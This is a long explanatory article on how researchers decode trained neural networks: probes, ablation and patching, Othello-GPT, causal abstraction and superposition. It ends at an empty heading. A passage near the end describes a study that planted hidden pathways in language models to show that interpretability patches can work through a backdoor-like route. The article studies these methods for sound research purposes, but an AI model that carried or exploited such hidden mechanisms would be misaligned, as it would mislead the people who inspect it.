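# Decoding the learned representations of trained AI systems

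## What a trained network holds, and what decoding it would mean

Decoding a trained AI system means working out what the numbers inside it stand for and how the system computes with them. The systems covered here are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic that turn an input, such as text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Researchers call this field mechanistic interpretability, and they disagree about how much of a network they must explain before they can say they understand it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

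Trained networks need decoding because of how people build them. Programmers write the training procedure and the architecture, which fixes what arithmetic the network does and in what order. They do not write the weights, the numbers that the arithmetic uses. In a language model, the weights start out as random values. The training procedure feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's guess at the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After a huge number of repetitions, the guesses are good. But the procedure only scores guesses, so it produces no record of what any weight is for. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, developers need only design the training process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

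Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* announces a mid-sized model with 27 billion weights that anyone can download. Those weights stay the same for every input, while the activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes as it processes an input, change. The Qwen team's model card lists 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so a six-token prompt produces about two million numbers, counting only one vector per token after each layer.

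Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares a network's weights and activations to two kinds of belief. The weights store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball even when the network is processing a recipe, much as a person still believes that Paris is in France while thinking about lunch. The activations hold only what the network is using at the moment.

### One prompt, followed through a transformer

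Most current language models are transformers, which treat text as a row of positions, one per token. The well-studied prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows how the parts of a transformer work together. A competent model continues it with "basketball". Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used this prompt in a review of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic published the review in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

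The network first embeds each token. It has a table with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and it copies out the rows for "Michael", "Jordan" and so on. Each row becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. At this stage the vector at "Jordan" holds little more than the token's identity, so it doesn't distinguish the person from the country or the river.

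Each layer then makes two additions to the vector. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, write the step in a form that simplifies to

h′ = h + a + m

where h is the vector that enters the layer, a is what the layer's attention part adds, m is what its feed-forward part adds, and h′ is the vector that goes on to the next layer. Researchers usually trace this view of the stream, as a shared memory that layers add to and do not overwrite, to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

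Attention moves information between positions through units called heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes two separate jobs within each head. Some of the head's weights determine which earlier positions to draw on, and others determine what to copy from them. At "Jordan", heads in the first layers bring in the information that the previous token was "Michael". The vector at "Jordan" now holds both names but does not yet represent the person.

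The feed-forward part (often called an MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights to produce a longer list of numbers, one per neuron. It then sets the negative numbers to zero or close to it, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to produce a vector of the original length. Beckmann gives an idealised example. Suppose one neuron adds the strength of "Michael" to the strength of "Jordan" and subtracts 1. For Michael Jordan the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the neuron is active. For Michael Duncan or Keith Jordan the sum is 0, so it stays inactive. The active neuron's outgoing weights add "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to the stream.

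The vector at "Jordan" can take in nothing from the words to its right, so the lookup there can't depend on which fact will be needed. As Nanda's review explains, the network has to look up everything it has stored about Jordan, Chicago as well as basketball, and leave it all at that position. The sport is needed only at "of", where attention heads in later layers copy in the relevant part of the vector at "Jordan". The last step, unembedding, multiplies the final vector at "of" by another fixed matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and "basketball" scores highest.

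Some newer models depart from this plan. In Qwen3.6-27B, three of every four layers replace standard attention with a substitute that needs less computation. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) examined a design that runs several residual streams in parallel, and warned that most existing interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly.

### How well the picture holds up

In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Nanda tested this account on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. They used 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football and whose sport the model already got right. The first two layers (0 and 1) combined the tokens of each name, roughly by adding them when the name had two. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 then turned the result into a vector from which a linear formula could recover the sport, with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. One attention head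 in layer 16 did much of the copying. When the researchers replaced the computation from that layer on with a formula built from that head's weights and the unembedding, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they fed in the names without a question, the sport could still be recovered with slightly lower accuracy, as expected if the lookup comes before the question.

Other work finds the same order of events. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) had already reported it for the older GPT-2, where the early and middle layers add information to the subject's vector and attention does most of the extraction. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites in every language model it tested: early layers at the subject's tokens, and middle-to-late layers at the last token. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that the push towards the right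 answer comes partly from the subject and partly from the words that state the relation, here "plays the sport of".

The idea that a fact is stored in one place is the least well supported part of this account. Hochman and colleagues ran 2,000 factual prompts through each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze the vector at the subject's tokens from a given layer upwards and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. On average it did from about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, so the lookup finishes early. But a typical fact needed several layers, and in about four out of five cases they found a different, deeper set of layers that produced the same answer. They conclude that the common view that particular feed-forward layers store particular facts is "simplistic and misleading". They leave open whether a network ever uses these alternative layers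 without intervention. Either way, the single Michael Jordan neuron is best treated as a simplified teaching example.

### Concepts as directions

So far "basketball" has been something that can sit in a vector alongside "Chicago", and it is fair to ask what that could mean when the vector is just 5,120 unlabelled numbers. The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives, an activation h is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

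h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here b is a constant vector, each v is a direction of length 1 that represents something a person could name, and each α is how much of it the activation contains. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the projection of the activation onto a direction gives a fair estimate of its α. For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, b is zero, and the basketball direction is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) has a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so it represents basketball strongly. The activation (4, −3) has the same length, but its projection is 0. Beckmann compares the directions to sliders, which attention and feed-forward layers push up or down as the token passes through.

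There is reason to expect a network to have one shared direction per layer for a concept such as basketball. Many different names should lead to the concept, and many parts of the network may need it, so sharing a direction is efficient. Nanda's review likens this to good code, in which modules exchange data through a common interface. By the same reasoning, we should expect exceptions where only one earlier mechanism produces a concept and only one later mechanism reads it, since the two can use a private format.

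The evidence is mixed, so the idea that networks represent features as directions remains a hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces part of its appeal to a 2013 finding about the vectors that networks assign to words. The difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the difference between "man" and "woman", which suggests a gender direction. Yet GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one. The survey also separates two claims that people often confuse. The strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, has a great deal of support, but it is hard to see what could refute it, and a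 result for one feature in one model may not hold for other features or models. Much of the literature still relies on the hypothesis as a working assumption to justify its tools. The number of perpendicular directions is also limited, to 5,120 in a space of 5,120 dimensions, but networks seem to fit in more features by letting their directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition.

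### Variables, algorithms and five requirements

If the hypothesis holds for basketball, someone who reads the concept off the vector at "Jordan" has read a variable, a value the network has stored, but has not learned how the network computed it. Similarly, a debugger can show a programmer that a total equals 42 without showing which line of code added it up. Nanda's review sorts interpretability techniques by whether they find the variables or the algorithm that computes them.

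Nanda's team could reliably read an athlete's sport from the network but could not work out how layers 2 to 6 produced it, in a project that took the equivalent of six or seven months of one person's full-time work. There may have been little structure to find. Nothing about the name Tim Duncan points to basketball, so the network has to memorise each athlete separately, and nothing in training particularly favoured doing that in tidy steps. Researchers have had more success with tasks that do have structure, though the algorithm may not be one a person would choose. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed value, as on a clock face. It used a Fourier transform, which turns the numbers into waves, where people would add and carry.

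Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: taking the network apart, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. It helps to list two more separately, explaining how the parts combine and stating what the account leaves out, so a decoding has five requirements.

1. Find the units. The obvious candidates are neurons, attention heads and layers, but a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over several layers.
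2. Say what each unit means. To call a direction "plays basketball" is to make a claim about every input, including the ones with no athletes in them.
3. Show that the network uses the units. The sport could be readable at "Jordan" without any later layer drawing on it. Researchers test this by changing that part of the activation and watching whether the answer changes.
4. Show how the units combine, here from two names to a person, from the person to a sport, and from the sport to the next word.
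5. Account for what remains. The word-linked representations in Anthropic's paper, for instance, make up less than 10% of the variance in any layer, according to Dehaene and Naccache's commentary. How small the remainder has to be is a matter of dispute.

Having every weight and activation meets none of these criteria. Anyone can download Qwen3.6-27B, run the prompt and save all two million numbers. Together with the weights, they are enough to reproduce the computation to the last digit. But the numbers come undivided, with no labels showing where "basketball" is represented, whether the later layers depend on that representation, or which of the 27 billion weights produced it.

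Researchers can try to decode a network by dividing it into parts and asking what role each part plays, or by starting with a concept, such as a particular sport, and looking for the part of the network that corresponds to it. The second approach is more direct, but it can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for.

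## Testing whether a named concept is encoded and used

Decoding is easiest when the researcher already knows what to look for. For example, a researcher might ask whether a model represents an athlete's sport at the last token of the athlete's name. Each athlete's sport is public knowledge, so the researcher can check the decoded answers. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a named property from the model's activations.

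### Fitting a probe

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect prompts that name athletes, and label each one with the right sport.
2. Run the network on every prompt and record the activation at one chosen layer and token.
3. Fit the probe to most of the recorded activations, leaving the network's own weights alone.
4. Score the probe on the activations left out of the fitting, and then on data of a different kind.

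*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the general form of a linear probe: multiply the activation by a matrix of weights, add a constant, and turn the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no question such as "basketball or not?", the standard choice is the logistic formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the athlete plays basketball. Fitting means adjusting w and b until p is close to 1 for the basketball players and close to 0 for everyone else. The weights w also define a direction in activation space, so a linear probe tests for the kind of representation that the linear representation hypothesis predicts.

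A simpler method requires no fitting. The researcher averages the activations for the basketball players and for the others separately, takes the difference between the two averages as w, and chooses the constant b so that the dividing line falls halfway between them.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the data are three basketball players and three baseball players. The basketball activations average (4, 5) and the baseball ones average (1, 1), so their difference is w = (3, 4). The halfway point is (2.5, 3), which gives b = −(3 × 2.5 + 4 × 3) = −19.5. An athlete whose activation is (3, 4) scores 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 − 19.5 = 5.5, which the logistic formula turns into a 0.996 probability of basketball. A positive score means basketball and a negative one means baseball.

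| Activation | Sport | Score, true labels | Shuffled label | Score, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | basketball | 5.5 | basketball | 0.5 |
| (4, 6) | basketball | 16.5 | basketball | 1.5 |
| (5, 5) | basketball | 15.5 | baseball | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | baseball | −15.5 | basketball | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | baseball | −16.5 | baseball | −1.5 |
| (2, 2) | baseball | −5.5 | baseball | −0.5 |
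| (3, 6), held out | basketball | 13.5 | – | 2.5 |
| (6, 4), held out | basketball | 14.5 | – | −2.5 |
| (0, 2), held out | baseball | −11.5 | – | 1.5 |
| (2, 0), held out | baseball | −13.5 | – | −2.5 |

The probe classifies all six training athletes and all four held-out athletes correctly. Shuffling the six training labels removes their connection to sport, but a logistic probe refitted to them can still reproduce all six, with w = (−1, 1) and b = −0.5. Its failure shows only on the held-out athletes, where it gets two of the four sports right, no better than chance.

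A perfect fit was a lucky accident with six points in two dimensions, but it is normal in a real model. With 5,120 numbers per activation, a linear probe can fit practically any labelling of up to 5,121 examples. A perfect score on the fitting data is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model encodes the concept.

Held-out prompts that closely resemble the training prompts are a weak test of a probe. Changing the wording, switching to another language, or using athletes from another era makes the test harder. If accuracy then collapses, the probe had picked up something specific to the original prompts.

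### Why a good score is not enough

A low score may mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it. One problem with a high score is that the probe may have memorised which labels go with which words. If "Jordan" appears in both the fitting data and the test data, a probe can learn that this name goes with basketball, and held-out prompts won't reveal it. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure such memorisation. They gave every word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing the network had learned could explain the labels, so accuracy on them measured how much the probe could memorise. A convincing probe does much better on the real task than on the control task.

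The more expressive a probe is, the less its success shows about the activations. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that a sufficiently expressive probe can succeed even on activations with no relevant structure, because the probe itself can learn the task. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

Correlated properties are harder to rule out. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that identifies a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words nearly always belong to one category, so the probe may only be recognising the word. One precaution is to compare the probe with a predictor that doesn't use the activations. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) did this for probes that predicted which steps in a model's reasoning were important. The probes beat a regression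 on surface features of the steps by a large margin, which makes it less likely that they were relying only on superficial cues.

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. For example, a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often study, has 3,072 neurons. The layer multiplies their outputs by a matrix to produce 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. This multiplication discards at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity. A probe on the neurons could read an athlete's sport perfectly from one of those dimensions, even though the rest of the network would never receive that information.

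*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found something similar in an experiment on a model's true-or-false answers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits an activation into many candidate features. They ranked the features by how much the probe relied on each, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the answer flipped the answer substantially more often than removing the same number of random features. Removing those that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behaviour.

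### Predicting activations from named properties

An ordinary probe also doesn't measure how much of a network's activations a property accounts for. Shen and colleagues give an example from wav2vec2, a network that processes speech. At the best layer for each task, one probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and another identified the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures don't show that speaker identity accounts for more of the activations, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

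Their encoding probe runs the other way and predicts the activation from the named properties. The researchers describe each moment of speech by its acoustics, its speech sounds, its speaker, its words and its grammar, and fit a linear regression from all of these to the activation. They then measure the unexplained variance:

unexplained variance = 1 − variance explained

Next they drop one group of properties, refit the regression and measure the unexplained variance again. Suppose all the properties leave 40% of the variance unexplained, and this rises to 42% when the speaker is dropped. The speaker then accounts for 2 percentage points that the other properties cannot explain. Keeping the other properties in the regression also controls for correlations among the properties.

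In the basic wav2vec2, and in a version trained further to transcribe speech, acoustics and speech sounds each contributed more than the speaker did. In a version trained to recognise speakers, the top layers encoded almost nothing except the speaker. When the speaker was left out of the analysis, the unexplained variance rose close to 1. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds in those layers with fair accuracy, because a classifier needs only a small trace of them.

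In both speech and text models, removing the grammatical properties from the regression made the predictions worse, even when the regression still had the words. So the networks encode some grammatical information beyond word identity, although the words contributed more to the predictions.

These rankings depend on how the researcher describes each property, since a richer description can explain more. A linear regression also misses nonlinear relationships. Shen and colleagues stress that the encoding probe is still observational. To find out whether the network uses a property, the researcher has to change how the network represents it.

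### Changing the activation

The common interventions all reset one part of an activation and let the network continue from there. For example, an activation of (7, 1) has a projection of 5 onto the earlier basketball direction, (0.6, 0.8). Removing that part leaves (4, −3).

| Intervention | New projection onto the basketball direction | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | (4, −3) |
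| Mean ablation | the average over many prompts, say 2 | (5.2, −1.4) |
| Activation patching | the value from another prompt, say 1 for a baseball player | (4.6, −2.2) |
| Steering | the old value plus a chosen amount, say 5 + 3 = 8 | (8.8, 3.4) |

Researchers can ablate a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer to test whether the network needs it. Mean ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with its average, often disturbs the network less than setting it to zero, because zero can be an unusual value for a normally active unit. Both methods can miss an important part, because other parts of the network sometimes take over when it is removed. Steering tests whether pushing activations along a direction is enough to change the output. A push can change the output even if the network hardly uses that direction, particularly when the push is large.

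Patching gives a more precise comparison, because the replacement value comes from a real input. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), an experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activation of one component, and inserts it while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

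A harder case involves GPT-2 small, which should complete "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 leave a signal at the last token that amounts to "skip the second name" here, or "skip the first name" when John comes first. Heads in later layers then copy the other name.

One can test this with a second prompt that differs only in the order of the two names: "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is still "Mary", but the signal should be the opposite. The measure is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averages about 3.5 without intervention, so the model gives the right name roughly 33 times the probability of the wrong one (e^3.5 ≈ 33).

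The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last token, just after layer 8, with the one from the other prompt. On average, the score difference fell by 123.6% of its starting value. A difference of 3.5 would become 3.5 × (1 − 1.236) ≈ −0.8, so the model would favour "John" by about two to one. The wrong name got the top score in 54.8% of cases. Since the prompts differed only in the order of the names, the patch shows that the residual stream at that point contains information about the order, and that this information affects the answer.

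### Othello-GPT

The best-known study combining probes and interventions is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which examined a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model just learns which words tend to follow which, or builds some picture of the situation behind them. They used Othello because natural language was too messy for a clean test. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player therefore has to know the colour of every disc to know which moves are legal.

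Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token was one of the 60 squares that a player can fill, and the network learned to predict the next move. The training data did not include the rules or the state of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time on a test that included games with that opening.

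Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but on the untrained network they were hardly better than linear probes. The researchers concluded that the trained network did represent the board, though not in a simple linear form.

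To find out whether the network used this board, they edited it. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to black. They had to repeat the edit at several successive layers, because later layers also use the unedited activations of earlier moves. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could reach that position.

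*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the first linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour, while the same network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to whoever is about to move. A black disc is "mine" before black's turn and "yours" before white's, so no single direction represents "black" throughout the game. Recovering the colour requires combining "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, which a nonlinear probe can do and a linear probe cannot.

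With the new "mine" and "yours" labels, linear probes were 90.9% accurate at the earliest layer tested and reached 99.6% at a later layer. With black and white labels, they reached at most 75%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the "mine" and "yours" probes work even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

The edits became simpler too. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They tested this on 1,000 positions, counting as errors both the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal ones it missed. The unedited network made 2.72 errors on average when measured against the edited board. The older editing method brought this down to 0.12, and the simple addition to 0.10. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02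 errors.

This evidence is unusually strong because probes could decode the board, the untrained network served as a control, and the edits changed the moves as the rules of Othello required. But Nanda and colleagues also found that the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From around the middle of the game, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that the network uses shortcuts late in the game, when few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves. The conclusion also depends heavily on which concept is tested. A researcher who had tested only for "black" and "white" would have rejected the linear representation hypothesis for a network that fits it very well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiments to larger and more varied models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and also found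 evidence of an internal board.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The Othello edits test one variable at a time. Researchers sometimes make the broader claim that a network follows a particular algorithm, whose variables depend on one another in a definite way. Causal abstraction makes that claim precise, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a theoretical foundation for the whole field. An algorithm abstracts a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect in both.

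In a small task that illustrates the test, the network receives four items and must answer yes if the first pair and the second pair both match, or if neither does. The proposed algorithm computes L (whether the first pair is equal) and R (whether the second pair is equal), then answers yes if L and R have the same value.

For the input A, A, B, C, L is true and R is false, so the algorithm answers no. If L is replaced with its value from another input, D, E, F, F, where it is false, then L and R are both false and the answer becomes yes. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by copying the part of the activation that supposedly holds L from the run on D, E, F, F into the run on A, A, B, C, then checks whether the network's answer also becomes yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

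A method called distributed alignment search can look for L even when no separate group of neurons holds it. The method learns a matrix W that rewrites the activation h as z = Wh. The researcher reserves some entries of z for L, others for R, and the rest for everything else. To swap L, they replace its entries with those from the other run and multiply by the inverse of W to recover an ordinary activation. Training adjusts W so that as many swaps as possible give the answer that the algorithm predicts, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

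W is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm that solves the task matches any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer each possible answer can be produced by some activation. A complicated enough map can identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would do, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The perfect match is therefore a result of the map's own computation.

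The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a simple algorithm that tracks the order of the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a nonlinear map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

Causal abstraction becomes informative again when researchers restrict the map in advance, usually by requiring it to be linear. In one of Sutter and colleagues' models, with 410 million weights, a powerful nonlinear map gave near-perfect matches throughout training. A linear map came close only once the model had finished training, and the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter and uses linear maps that can't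 amplify anything. It also helps to require that the map work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a nonlinear map on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low.

A linear map can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and admit that they can't formally justify their own inclination towards linear ones. A good match also doesn't show that the algorithm is the only one that fits, because many different algorithms can match the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises this question of uniqueness. Causal abstraction can therefore show that an algorithm is consistent with the swaps someone has tried, given an assumption about how the network stores its variables.

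### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Even a linear search can find a direction that changes the network's answer but plays no part in how the network normally computes it. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The output therefore always equals x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if its value changed, but its value is always 0.

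We now patch from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values for the two inputs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Copying the projection along that direction adds (2, 2, 0) to the second set and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third unit. The difference between the inputs came from the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, and the effect on the output came from the second, which was dormant before the patch. The third unit did not change.

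They then found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 small. Distributed alignment search found a direction among the neurons of the layer 8 feed-forward part, which earlier work had found to play no significant role in choosing between Mary and John. Patching along this direction reduced the score difference by 46.7%. Yet patching the whole feed-forward part raised the difference by 8%, which is hard to explain if that part carries the signal. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction and patched along the rest, the reduction fell to 13.5%. When they ran the same check on a direction in the residual stream, where the signal should be, the effect fell only slightly, from 140.7% to 127.5%.

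Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later parts of the network ignore, so a genuine representation may well include some of that variation. They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, because the feed-forward patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended the score difference as the better measure, because several components may each influence the choice of name without being enough to change it. They also concede that which direction counts as the real one in the toy network is partly a matter of choice, since rotating the hidden units can swap the directions' roles. Makelov and colleagues have the better argument about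 GPT-2, because patching the whole layer didn't reproduce the effect.

The underlying difficulty is that interventions can create activations that the network never produces by itself. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common methods routinely produce such unnatural activations in real models. These are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if they set off a computation that normal inputs never trigger.

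Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such computations on purpose. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, with up to 7 billion weights, that stayed inactive on every test prompt. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful patches had depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the successes of distributed alignment search came mainly through the planted route. The search is optimised to change the answer, and a shortcut can do that as well as the real mechanism. Measuring the distance between patched and natural activations didn't help, because on this task the misleading patches tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the genuine patches did.

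Results were much better in the same models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range, whether Liu and Chen patched whole activations, differences between averages or directions that the search had found. However, this test can't rule out hidden pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range. When they planted some of those, the test caught at most 2.6% of the misleading patches. In one suspicious case, they barred the search in Qwen2.5-7B from the most obvious directions and had it look for others that controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. About 30% of its successes depended on neurons pushed outside their normal range.

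## Finding unnamed concepts with sparse autoencoders

Researchers could use the rules of Othello to work out which concepts to probe for in Othello-GPT. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, and anyone writing one could easily leave out some of the concepts researchers most want to find, such as a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers can instead record a large number of activations without labels, look for a set of directions that can reconstruct all of them, and then work out what each direction represents.

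Single neurons are a poor starting point for finding concepts because many respond to several unrelated things. This may be due to superposition, in which feature directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to observe it directly.

### Five features in two dimensions

Their toy network receives five numbers, one per feature. Each number is often zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list, x, into two numbers, h = Wx, and then recover all five from those two:

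output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature in the two-dimensional space. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b holds a constant (a bias) for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The reading for a feature is the overlap between h and that feature's direction, plus the bias. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between the output and x, with more weight on the features that the researchers marked as important.

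When no feature was ever zero, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four features and arranged them in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

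Suppose the pentagon is regular and each direction has length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so they overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The table numbers the features in order around the pentagon and uses a bias of −0.31.

| Feature | Only 1 active: overlap | After bias and ReLU | 1 and 3 active: overlap | After bias and ReLU |
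|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the small negative bias and the ReLU remove every false reading. They also lower the true reading from 1 to 0.69, but the network can correct this by making its directions about 20% longer and the bias a little more negative.

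When features 1 and 3 are both active, they nearly cancel each other, leaving each with a reading of 0.19. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each. After the bias and the ReLU, only feature 2 has a positive reading, even though it was not in the input.

Superposition is therefore useful only when such collisions are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature and only 2% contain two or more. If each is active half the time, 81% of inputs contain two or more, and the pentagon is nearly useless.

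Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved how much superposition can help in a variant of the model that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. Let p be the chance that a feature is active and d the number of dimensions. Without superposition, the network can reduce its error by an amount proportional to pd. If the activation is cubic and features are very sparse, superposition increases this reduction to an amount proportional to pd³, provided there are enough features to store. For ten dimensions, the reduction is on the order of 100 times larger, ignoring constants.

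Superposition is also one reason why a linear probe can score poorly on a feature that the network does represent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two yes-or-no features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. To judge a readout they use the variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the true values)

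A ReLU readout makes mistakes only when both features are active and h is 0. If each feature is active 5% of the time, the ReLU readout explains about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains exactly half, no matter how rare the features are.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize", and thought the neat geometry might be partly specific to their toy model. There is suggestive evidence from language models. Shi and colleagues describe a study of the Pythia models in which individual neurons in early layers responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of three of them picked out one compound word almost perfectly. That study was not meant to show that the network held more features than neurons. Some researchers also argued in 2026 that the field had overstated superposition.

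### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

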